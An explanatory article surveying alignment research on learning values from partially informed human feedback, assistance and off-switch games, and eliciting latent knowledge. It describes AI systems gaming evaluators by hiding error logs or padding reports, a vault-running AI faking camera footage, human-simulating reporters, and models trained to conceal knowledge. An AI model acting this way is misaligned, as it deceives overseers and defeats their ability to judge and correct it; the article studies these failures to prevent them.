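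This is a case of residual ambiguity, and the general definition follows from the two equations. Let *R*′ be a change to the weights. No feedback can reveal the change if ⟨ε(*o*), *R*′⟩ = 0 for every observation *o*. The change still affects true value if ⟨λ(ξ), *R*′⟩ is not zero for some ξ that could happen. The residual ambiguity is the set of differences in true value that undetectable changes can make. In the example, the undetectable changes have the form (0, *t*) and shift the value of plan B by 4*t*.

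### When the ambiguity disappears

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if every undetectable change to the weights is also harmless. Let 𝒱 be the set of weights that the learner considers possible, ker(ℰ) the changes that alter no feedback, and ker(Λ) the changes that alter no true value. The model is complete when

ker(ℰ) ∩ 𝒱 ⊆ ker(Λ) ∩ 𝒱.

Their main theorem gives a more practical test. A model is complete if the true features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of features that the person has believed in at some point:

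λ(ξ) = Σ *Z*(ξ, *o*) ε(*o*), summed over the observations *o*, for some numbers *Z*(ξ, *o*).

If the learner knows nothing about the weights in advance, the model is complete only if it passes this test. If it passes, the same numbers give the true value of ξ, which is the sum over *o* of *Z*(ξ, *o*) times the feedback on *o*.

Plans A and B fail the test because no combination of (1, 0) and (1, 0) gives (1, 4). We can therefore add plan C, a refrigerant that leaks and makes the people in the room slightly ill. They notice and give it a score of 5.

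| Plan | True strengths (cooling, illness) | Believed strengths | Feedback | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| B | (1, 4) | (1, 0) | 10 | −10 |
| C | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 5 | 5 |

Plan A shows that the weight on cooling is 10, and plan C shows that 10 + *w* = 5, so *w* = −5. The learner can now correctly value plan B at −10. In terms of the theorem, (1, 4) is four times (1, 1) minus three times (1, 0), and four times 5 minus three times 10 is −10. The person still doesn't understand plan B and would give it a 10.

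Lang and Forré give a similar example about computer code. An evaluator overlooks a security vulnerability, so a reward that favours vulnerabilities fits the feedback as well as the true one does. Showing the evaluator one more piece of code, whose vulnerability they do spot, removes the ambiguity. In another example, a child's ratings of four stories are enough to reveal how she feels about rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Three ratings are enough if the learner knows in advance that her feelings about scariness and moral lessons are exact opposites.

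These results weaken the argument that asking people questions must fail as an agent's search widens. An agent could still use people's answers when its plans go far beyond what they understand, as long as those plans only recombine benefits and harms that people recognise elsewhere. The theory requires that, for every kind of problem that could occur, there are some cases in which people can detect it. The earlier model with three hypotheses does not meet this requirement, because beyond *x* = 5, *h*₂ and *h*₃ differ by 4(*x* − 5), which acts like a feature that is absent from every plan people can judge. A new kind of conscious experience might be a real example, because there may be no simple case in which people could recognise it, as there is for the leaking refrigerant.

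A learner with an incomplete model still has to choose a plan. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the plan with the best worst case across all rewards that fit the feedback. Without plan C, a learner that knew only that *w* lay between −5 and 5 would assume −5 and choose plan A. This is sensible here, but if *w* could be any number, the worst case for plan B would be infinitely bad. The learner would have to reject any plan with any amount of the unfamiliar feature, even if the plan were harmless or beneficial.

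### What happens if the learner ignores the person's beliefs

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people compare outputs and a learner fits a reward to their choices. The usual version assumes that people see everything relevant. If the learner in the refrigerant example assumed this, it would treat the 10 for plan B as a judgement of (1, 4), and no weights would fit all three scores. The least-squares fit gives illness a weight of about +0.4, and the learner prefers B to A.

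Lang, Foote and colleagues had already studied this mistake in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assume that a person prefers one course of events to another with probability σ(β(*G* − *G*′)), where *G* and *G*′ are their values, σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. If the person sees everything, enough comparisons reveal all the differences in value and therefore the best way to behave. But if the person sees only part of what happens, RLHF rewards behaviour that looks good to them.

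The paper's main theorem covers observations that depend on events without any randomness. Suppose that the behaviour RLHF favours is not truly the best, and that the truly best behaviour doesn't look best. Then the favoured behaviour must have at least one of two faults:

- *Deceptive inflation*: it looks better than the truly best behaviour, and people overestimate it more.
- *Overjustification*: people underestimate it less, but it is really worse, because it gives up something valuable to make a good impression.

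Software installation can produce either fault. An agent can hide error messages, so a failed installation leaves an empty log. If the person thinks an empty log means the agent probably never tried, they will rate the empty log above a visible failure, and the agent learns to hide errors. In another case, a successful installation leaves the log empty by default. A suspicious person assumes that the agent skipped the job, so the agent learns to produce a long log that the person would rather not read. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

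Lang and colleagues then gave the learner the correct model of the person's beliefs and tested it in four toy settings with a simulated human. Ordinary RLHF led to the wrong action in all four, while the learner with the belief model chose the right one in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. In the setting where the learner failed, a successful installation looked the same to the human whether or not the agent had suppressed errors. The feedback therefore determined only an average of the values of the two cases, and a reward that greatly favoured suppressing errors fitted it perfectly.

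They also proved that if no ambiguity remains, small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values. The size of the value errors depends on how clearly people recognise each feature. If the learner assumes that people saw illness of strength 1.05 in plan C when they saw 1, it values plan B at about −9 instead of −10. But suppose the only illness people ever noticed had a strength of 0.1, and the plan that caused it scored 9.5. A learner that assumed 0.15 would value plan B at about −3.3. The belief model is again off by 0.05, but the error in the value is about seven times larger.

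### Building a belief model that nobody could write down

Nobody can list everything a person cares about, let alone everything they would believe in every situation, so Lang and Forré ask when a substitute could replace the true belief model. A substitute *covers* the true model if, for any weights in the true model, it has weights that produce the same true values and the same feedback. If the substitute is also complete, any weights in it that fit the feedback will give the correct value for every course of events.

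One way for a substitute to cover the true model is through a *linear ontology translation*, a fixed linear map Ψ from the substitute's features to the person's. If the substitute has true strengths λ̂ and believed strengths ε̂, the map must satisfy

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) and Ψ(ε̂(*o*)) = ε(*o*).

The map only has to exist. Nobody needs to know what it is, so the AI doesn't have to explain its concepts to anyone.

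Suppose the AI distinguishes illness caused by leaks from illness caused by ultraviolet light, while the person cares only about the total. The map adds the two together, so the AI's model covers the person's. But feedback on plan C now determines only the weight on illness from leaks. Plan B's true strengths in the AI's terms are (1, 0, 4), and the feedback doesn't determine the weight on the 4. This is consistent with the theorem, because a covering model can leave more ambiguity than the true one but never less. The learner needs either an answer about another case, where people can see that sunlight has made someone ill, or prior knowledge that the cause of an illness makes no difference. People can supply either without learning any atmospheric chemistry.

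Lang and Forré show how prior knowledge can help in a tiny grid world where a robot hand presses a button. The evaluator watches from below, so they can't tell which row the hand or the button is in. Some ambiguity remains if the learner allows mirror-image scenes to have different values, but it disappears if the learner assumes that the evaluator values them equally.

For realistic cases, the proposal is to use a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data, such as a language model. The steps would be:

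1. Give the model the observations that people rated, in a way that makes its internal activations reflect what those people believed. These activations serve as ε̂(*o*).
2. Train a linear *reward probe*, a set of weights on the activations, to predict the people's feedback.
3. Give the model the full record of a course of events, let it use everything it knows, and take its activations as λ̂(ξ).
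4. Apply the same probe to these activations to estimate the true value, then train an agent to maximise it.

There is some evidence that the required map could exist. Researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to directions in language models' activation space, and *sparse autoencoders*, a tool for interpreting these models, use linear maps to extract such concepts.

The first step is the hardest. The model can read exactly what people read if they went wrong only because information was missing, but if they saw everything and misunderstood it, the model has to misunderstand it in the same way. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. They admit that a model might imitate a person's answers while its activations still represent the truth. The learner would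 then pair the person's 10 for plan B with activations that represent the illness, and would make the same mistake as ordinary RLHF. An earlier version might share the person's blind spots, but the same map Ψ has to work for both versions, and the training between them may have rearranged the activations. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments on these options.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) respond to the 2024 paper by objecting that belief models need someone to specify the beliefs by hand, which doesn't carry over to open-ended tasks. They instead train a monitor to read the full record of an agent's actions and write a critique, which a separate verifier checks. The monitor earns *c* points for exposing real deception, 0 for correctly reporting that there was none, and −*c* for anything else.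 The agent loses reward whenever the verifier confirms a deception. If the verifier is always right and the penalty is always larger than what the agent could gain by deceiving, honest behaviour is the only stable outcome. If the verifier makes mistakes, the monitor still does best by being accurate as long as the verifier's average error stays below *c*/2, because the best correct critique always scores at least *c* more than an incorrect one. The penalties must also remain large enough to deter the agent.

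In role-playing tests with small language models, this method beat the strongest alternative by 26% on preventing deception. It removes the need to model anyone's beliefs, but it needs a verifier that can tell a valid critique from an invalid one. That is reasonable to expect when the full record shows a hidden error message, but much less so when nobody can tell what the recorded events will lead to.

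### Where the assumptions matter most

The theory assumes that the AI knows the true features, in addition to having a good belief model. An AI that knew no more about the ozone layer than the engineers of the 1930s would represent plan B as (1, 0) and value it at 10. The approach therefore works best for an AI that understands the world much better than its evaluators do, which is the situation that makes oversight difficult.

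The theory also assumes that value is linear, so that four units of illness are four times as bad as one. If the harm grew with the square of the amount, plan C would still score 5, but plan B would be worth 10 − 80 = −70, and the learner would put it at −10. Lang and Forré leave non-linear value as an open problem.

The linear assumption is most doubtful for extreme plans, where small errors in the person's answers also cause the largest mistakes. Suppose value really is linear but the person gives plan C a 5.1 instead of a 5, so the learner estimates *w* at −4.9. It then values plan B at −9.6, which is close to the true value. But it values a plan with strengths (200, 401) at about 35, well above plan A's 10, when that plan is really worth −5. Because of Goodhart's Curse, an agent that picks the highest estimate will tend to choose such plans, even when the answers leave no ambiguity in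 principle.

Real answers are also much noisier than the theory assumes. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats each comparison as a one-bit message that a person sends after looking into the matter for a while. The answers can vary a great deal while containing almost no information about what the person would prefer after proper thought. The paper derives lower bounds on the number of answers any method needs, even one that chooses each question based on earlier answers. Fewer answers might be enough if the evaluator were more attentive.

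### When the agent decides what to show and whether to ask

So far the evaluator has only supplied data. In an *assistance game*, a person and an AI act together toward the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. Asking questions can then emerge as part of a good strategy. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which each side sees only part of the world. They find that an AI with exactly the right goal may still have reason to limit what the person sees.

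One reason is that this can serve as a disambiguation query. Suppose a user is choosing between two computers, and the assistant wants to know whether she generally prefers machines built around graphics chips or around ordinary processors. Both computers have ordinary processors, so her choice won't reveal this. If she picks the one she likes better, the assistant's best move is to make one of them look like a graphics machine and see what she does. This reason disappears if the two can communicate freely, because the user can then state her preference. But Emmons and colleagues point out that communication takes time and effort, and they expect that people and AI systems will sometimes misunderstand each other.

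Another reason is that more information can lead to worse choices. In one example, a user chooses between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual tells her which is right and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is right. If she follows the logistic choice rule with β = 1, which makes mistakes more likely when the options seem close in value, she averages about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The difference is small, but it means an assistant can't assume that the most complete explanation will get the best answer.

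Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, ask when an AI should seek a person's approval. In their model, an AI can act, shut itself down, or wait for the person to approve the action or switch the AI off. Earlier work showed that an AI that is unsure what a person wants can always defer to her if she is rational and knows everything it knows. Garber and colleagues show that this is not always true when she knows less than the AI.

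In their example, an agent has some code for deleting files, which was written for either the old or the new version of an operating system. Only the user knows which version she has, and only the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely:

| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

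Not running the code is worth 0. If the agent always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse when she has the old system and approve when she has the new one, for an average of 1. The agent can raise the average to 1.75 by asking only about new code and running old code without asking, since the worst result of running old code is only −1. So an agent that shares the user's goal exactly has a reason not to ask her, even though she is perfectly rational.

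If the agent could tell her which kind of code it had, she could make the right decision every time, and the average would be 2. However, Garber and colleagues found cases where a better-informed person, or a limited channel for messages, led the agent to ask less often under the best joint policy. The payoff never fell as a result, but a designer who wants people to keep control can't assume that a higher payoff will bring more control.

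## Can any set of questions separate what is true from what looks true?

In the file-deletion example, the user lacked a fact that only the agent knew. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how people could train an AI to report such facts truthfully when they can't check its reports. People now question the AI, but it still learns from human labels which answers are good. Two goal hypotheses fit those labels equally well, one that a good answer is true and the other that a person would believe it.

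The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published the report. The problem is usually called ELK, after the report's title. "Latent knowledge" is what a model has learned and uses but doesn't express.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond with a vast number of sensors and actuators. Its owner doesn't know how to operate it, so an AI runs it. The AI contains a *predictor*, which takes the latest camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera would show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest.

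People can't follow most of the action sequences, but they can see whether a video shows a diamond. The video might show one even if the AI has swapped the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. If the best honest plan has a 95% chance of keeping the diamond on its pedestal, and a plan that fakes the video has a 99% chance of showing a diamond there, the search will choose the second plan.

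This kind of danger can't begin while people can detect every deception, because they would give a deceptive plan a low rating. It begins when the search finds a deception that they can't detect and that looks better than honest protection. The two thresholds may be close together, because the search selects for whatever the evaluators fail to notice.

Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras would be sensible but insufficient, because sophisticated enough plans might defeat them too, and people would be in an arms race with their own security system. Christiano and colleagues would rather use what the predictor already represents. If it correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond because a thief has put up a screen, something in its computation must reflect the screen. The owner could then ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and reject any plan for which the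 answer is no, without having to understand the theft.

This is *narrow elicitation*, getting true answers only to questions that already have a clear meaning for people. The owner knows what a diamond is and wants to keep it, so only the plan is hard to understand. If training can't produce a truthful answer even here, cases where people don't understand the outcome either will presumably be harder.

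### Two reporters that no label can tell apart

People add a *reporter* to the predictor, a part that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in words. The obvious way to train the reporter is on examples where a weak AI runs the vault, because its attempts at tampering are clumsy enough for people to label what happened with confidence. They then hope the reporter will also answer truthfully about plans they can't follow.

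To see how this could go wrong, the report assumes that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The person's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

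- The *direct translator* works out the person's variables from the predictor's. It looks through the points in space, finds the diamond and says where it is in the person's terms.
- The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video. It works out what a person would conclude from them and reports that.

| What happens to the diamond | Evaluator's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
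|---|---|---|---|
| It stays on the pedestal | "There" | "There" | "There" |
| A robber takes it in full view | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A robber hides the theft behind an obvious photograph | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | "There" | "Gone" | "There" |

The two reporters differ only in the last case. If people label only what they are sure they understand, that case won't be in the training data. Adding it would make things worse, because the evaluator's label is wrong and counts against the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. A KWIK learner would permanently discard the direct translator after that one label.

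No label that the evaluator gives after watching the video can rule out the human simulator, because the simulator always gives the same answer as the evaluator. There is an obvious reason for the simulator, unlike the contrived *h*₃, to be wrong exactly where humans can no longer judge what is true.

Even a few labelling mistakes would favour the human simulator, since it can copy them. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they think people could make such mistakes rare enough. For example, training could penalise an answer only when the evaluator is confident that another answer is clearly better, and an AI critic could point out reasons for doubt. If the honest reporter needs 10,000 labels, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable, but even with perfect labels, training would favour neither reporter.

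### What a counterexample proves

The report proceeds as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that training might produce a bad reporter. The builder can reply that this world is inconsistent or that training would still produce the honest reporter. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

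In a valid counterexample, the model must understand the question, give an unambiguously wrong answer, and in some sense know that the answer is wrong. For example, the model might predict the theft in detail and then answer that the diamond is still there. A dispute about whether a diamond is still the same one after someone has slowly replaced its atoms would not count.

But the breaker doesn't have to show that the bad outcome is likely. Real networks probably don't reason with one tidy Bayes net, as Christiano and colleagues admit, but they argue that a method meant to work however the AI thinks should at least work for an AI that thinks this way. A successful counterexample therefore shows that a training strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail on any system people actually build.

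The authors focus on the worst case because methods that work on human-level systems might stop working soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and little time to find replacements. They also describe two more optimistic views. Training on easy questions might generalise well in practice, or people might rely on weaker AIs whose work they can check until those AIs help find a better method. Someone who holds either view could accept every counterexample in the report and still expect things to go well.

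### Three attempts to get better labels

The labels didn't rule out the human simulator because they came from someone who saw only the actions and the video. In each of the next proposals, the builder tries to get labels from someone who knows more.

A trusted human operator could run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer checks three others, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the diamond as not safe, which counts against a reporter that simulates the observer.

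The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, one who checks all one hundred flaws. This reporter matches every label the operator can produce, as long as the predictor detected the trick. But if the AI later corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows, the simulated person won't know it either, so the reporter will report that the diamond is safe.

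AI systems could teach people about transistors and anything else the predictor knows. The operator could then devise tricks that depend on this knowledge and label them correctly. Debate and amplification are methods for getting such help safely, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they work.

The breaker replies that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Unlike learning science, it doesn't require anyone to understand each step. The report compares a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second system could cost far more to train. If so, a developer with a limited budget gets a predictor that relies on knowledge the assistants can't yet teach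 people. A reporter that simulates the best-informed human those assistants can produce will then still miss some tampering.

This counterexample depends on cost. A solution is meant to need only slightly more computation than training the AI without it, since developers would otherwise be tempted to leave it out. Suppose training the predictor costs $1 billion and teaching people everything it has learned costs another $10 billion. A government willing to pay the full $11 billion, and able to stop anyone else from skipping the teaching, would have an answer to the breaker's counterexample.

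People could also let gradient descent do the learning, then adopt the best model it finds. In a speculative method called *imitative generalization*, gradient descent searches for the change to the human's Bayes net that would let people predict the videos best. A person then uses the improved net to run the vault and label what happens. People might learn how transistors behave this way while keeping their ordinary ideas of diamonds and robbers.

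But the best-predicting net might not contain those ideas. The breaker imagines one that predicts every pixel without a variable for "diamond". A person who adopted it could say what the camera would show but not whether the diamond was there, which is the same position they were in at the start.

### Matching an unfamiliar model to familiar things

The breaker's last reply is an *ontology mismatch*, where the AI divides up the world differently than people do. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding which parts of the AI's model correspond to things people care about.

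The standard example is an AI that models the world as atoms while people think in solid objects. An AI's concepts could also be higher-level than people's. For example, it might predict society from principles about how ideas spread, without ever representing an individual person's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones. They thought language models might already use such concepts in some of their thinking.

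Under the heading "So are we just stuck now?", the report gives a reason for hope. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and handed us the code. Discovering the rules for ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code we could watch the simulation run and compare it with the world we know. Once someone correctly matched parts of the code to everyday objects, it might be obvious that the match was right. By the report's guess, this could take just a few years.

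However, being shown the answer isn't always enough, as with the air conditioner blueprint, and the authors aren't satisfied with the hope. They want a procedure that would let people tell that a match was correct for any model, even if the procedure was too slow to use in practice. Without one, a search for a reporter that seems right to people could find the human simulator again.

### Why the fix moves inside the model

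If two reporters give the same answers on every labelled case, only something other than those answers can separate them. The report therefore turns to *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for some feature of how the reporter works. Training then minimises

errors on labelled questions + penalty.

The two reporters make the same number of errors, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty.

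A penalty on complexity could work well in tests on small systems but start favouring the wrong reporter as predictors become more sophisticated. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, while the direct translator only has to specify where the predictor represents each human concept. But the simulator stays the same size as the predictor grows, and the translator may not. Suppose the simulator takes 1,000 units to describe, and the translator takes 100 for each layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and the person's. The translator is simpler with 4 layers, at 400 units, but with 12 layers it takes 1,200, so the penalty would favour the simulator.

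Penalising computation time has a similar weakness. The direct translator may be able to look up what the predictor has already worked out, while the human simulator has to go through a person's reasoning from the beginning. But if the predictor's net has 10¹³ variables, finding the right ones could be slow, and simulating a person might be fairly quick if the training cases are easy. Christiano and colleagues thought this approach was more promising than the others they had considered so far. Well-chosen hard cases might make the human simulator take longer than the direct translator, but they can't be so hard that both reporters fail, as they would on an encrypted message.

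Another idea uses the order in which the predictor works things out. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and hides the theft behind a screen, which rips an hour later. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether people will see the rip. A penalty for waiting should favour the direct translator. The breaker replies with a careful robber who disables the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Then what people will believe is settled before what happens to the diamond, so the human simulator can answer sooner.

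People could also compare the reporter's answers across many situations. If it reports tampering in one case but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering is harder to see, it is probably simulating a human. A bad reporter might learn to pass these checks, but it would have to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of situations, which could take more computation than answering truthfully. The paper describes its own argument against this approach as "very far from watertight".

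Christiano put the chance that ELK has any worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Proposals won prizes if they survived all the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but ARC found new counterexamples to the winning approaches. One winning proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world has changed only slightly. For example, in a series of thefts, a screen might go up in front of the camera faster each time, until it goes up between two frames. The human simulator answers "gone" for every theft until the screen is that fast, then switches to "there", while the direct translator answers "gone" throughout.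 The test needs a way to tell that two situations are close, and the obvious way is to compare the predictor's internal states. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" can describe a very different situation while barely changing the internal state.

Several other proposals would train the reporter on a series of increasingly capable evaluators, in the hope that it generalises to the truth. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) objected that the reporter might simulate an evaluator only slightly better than any in the training data, who could still miss some kinds of tampering. Labelling each example with the quality of its evaluator doesn't clearly help, because the reporter never sees an example labelled as coming from a perfect evaluator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a version of this idea to language models. It trains a model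 under a range of oversight standards, then asks it, once deployed, to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. ARC's objection still applies, since none of the training examples come from an ideal evaluator.

### Checking for the usual reason

The Alignment Research Center then tried to avoid translation altogether. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano proposes collecting cases in which the diamond really stayed in the vault and finding out what leads the predictor to show it on camera. The usual reason might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. For a new plan, people would ask whether the diamond appears on camera for that reason. If a robber has swapped it for a fake between two frames, the camera shows the same picture, but for a different reason.

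This requires a precise account of what an explanation is and a way to find one inside a large network, though nobody would have to find where the predictor's net represents "diamond". The method could also raise false alarms. If the AI saves the diamond with a new kind of lock, the reason the diamond is still there may also be new, and people would have to decide whether to approve a plan they don't understand.

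The idea has not yet overcome these difficulties. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent and personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC now concentrates on estimating how a network will behave from its weights instead of from samples of its output. One of its algorithms estimates the average output of a simple type of network more efficiently than random sampling, at least for typical weights. This approach could eventually help estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, but someone would still have to define "catastrophic" in a form it could use.

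Other researchers built small versions of the vault. One of the datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) uses edited text in place of a diamond. Each example has a passage and a list of conditions, each of which triggers one or more edits to the passage if it holds. The last condition triggers three particular edits, and three questions about the edited passage serve as the cameras, checking for signs of those edits. Other conditions can trigger similar-looking edits, so the answer to all three questions may be "yes" even though the last condition is false. The task is to tell when this has happened. The set-up is artificial, as the paper acknowledges, but it lets researchers measure whether a method can distinguish a real success from a faked one.

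### Finding truth inside language models

Most experiments on ELK ask language models questions that researchers can already answer. This lets the researchers score a method, but they can't test the case where nobody knows the truth.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) provided some of the earliest evidence. Its method looks for a direction in a model's internal activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. The method uses no human labels, so it can't learn human mistakes from them. Across six models and ten sets of questions, its accuracy was on average 4% higher than that of asking the model directly, and it stayed high when prompts pushed the model towards wrong answers.

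However, what people believe passes the same test as what is true, because a person who believes a statement will usually reject its negation. The method could therefore find the human simulator's answers instead of the direct translator's.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then used linear probes on the models' activations to recover the truth. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random true answer above a random false one. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. If AUROC were 0.9 in truthful contexts and 0.5 in untruthful ones, for example, the probe would score about 0.86 and 0.80, respectively.

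A linear probe is about as simple as a reporter can be, so this result suggests that a strict limit on complexity can favour truthful reporters in present-day models. The lower figure for harder questions is more relevant to ELK. It is encouraging that most of the gap closed, but people could still check the answers to these questions, even though they were harder than the training questions. Mallen and colleagues also tested a method that flags unusual internal processing, an idea similar to ARC's proposal. It detected the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

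Later work looks for the relevant parts of the network more deliberately. *MechELK* (2026) first locates activations that seem to carry knowledge, then intervenes on them to rule out coincidental correlations, and uses them to draw out the knowledge without retraining the model. It identified latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows, on the theory that a model may interpret its own states better than an outside tool can.

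Sometimes a model has the words for what it knows but has learned not to say them. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. In a larger study later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One family, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting it continue. These results are good evidence that people can get past a learned refusal, but weaker evidence about ontology mismatch, because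 a secret word or a user's gender already has a simple human description.

Methods that work without labels also depend on which concepts are most salient to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an algorithm that looks for labels that are logically consistent and help predict one another. To show its limits, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The algorithm did no better than chance at predicting which poems this person would like, because nothing about the poems would lead a model to that idea of quality.

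Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another feature stands out more than truth. For each school maths problem, they gave models a correct and an incorrect solution and marked one at random. In one version, the prompt said that a character agreed with the marked solution, and in another, that solution had extra punctuation. They tested methods that use no labels and a probe trained on easy number comparisons, which is close to the ELK report's original plan of training on easy cases. Performance fell most when the irrelevant feature was most noticeable to the model. With political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was accurate.

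The same study tested two other conditions that a real SmartVault would probably face. Tampering might be rare, so in some training sets of computer commands, 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. Some questions might also have no answer that the model could know, so the researchers mixed maths problems with political value judgements and checked whether the methods were less confident about the judgements. No method was reliable under any of the three conditions. Using several probes together, or combining easy labelled cases with hard unlabelled ones, helped only partly.

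These tests used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, which had to judge each statement without reasoning step by step, so newer models might do better. Even so, the mistakes resemble the one the ELK report predicted. When a character in the prompt agreed with a wrong solution, some methods reported the character's opinion instead of the right answer, even though people could easily have checked the maths.

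## Arguments that people need not understand the whole outcome

Even if someone found a way to train an AI to report truthfully what it knows, people could ask only about things they have words for, and a plan might go wrong in ways they can't describe. Some researchers think people could still manage by asking simpler questions, leaving the hard ones to their future selves, having the AI predict what better-informed people would say, or turning down every plan they can't follow.

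### Asking why things look normal

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They argue that keeping people safe is much like keeping a diamond in a vault. If the AI keeps people alive and well and leaves them room to grow wiser, they can work out later what they want from the future. No one has to define exactly what counts as "alive" or "healthy", because nobody is near the borderline in a future that is going well, and if it's unclear whether a person is still alive, something has already gone wrong.

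The evaluator can ask about causes. When a predicted video shows contented people, the ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs, they went on with their lives, and a working camera filmed them. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be actors or automata, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. In each case, somebody had to work hard to make the video look normal. A moving picture, for example, could show almost anything. The AI only has to tell the evaluator that the ordinary explanation is false, not describe the technology involved. Even if the AI can say only that "something beyond your ken happened", the evaluator can reject the plan.

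This works even when the AI's concepts are very different from a person's. An AI might represent the world as constantly changing physical fields, with nothing that corresponds to a chair. If someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, the AI should still say yes, because "it's the same chair" is how people explain why the chair at 7:06 looks like the one at 7:05. But if somebody swapped it for an identical chair in between, saying that nothing had happened to it would be plainly false, even if the swap relied on principles unknown to humans. The same goes if somebody replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time. People could argue about whether it is still the same chair, but the evaluator only needs to know that it looks the same because somebody chose matching pieces.

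A harder example is an AI that makes a strawberry from scratch and puts it on a plate. Nobody has defined which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so "Is that a strawberry?" may have no correct answer. The evaluator can instead ask where the object came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant, and so on back to a plant that was alive before the AI did anything unusual. An object that the AI assembled by an alien process has no such history. An evaluator who insists on the ordinary history will reject some good strawberries, but won't have to judge anything at the level of atoms.

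An AI can sometimes answer in people's own terms even when their theory is wrong. Suppose they believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because the word refers, however badly, to whatever causes that pattern of illness. If someone poisoned the guests, it should say that miasma was not the cause. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is less clear here than in the chair example, because the miasma theory is too poor to support many clear statements.

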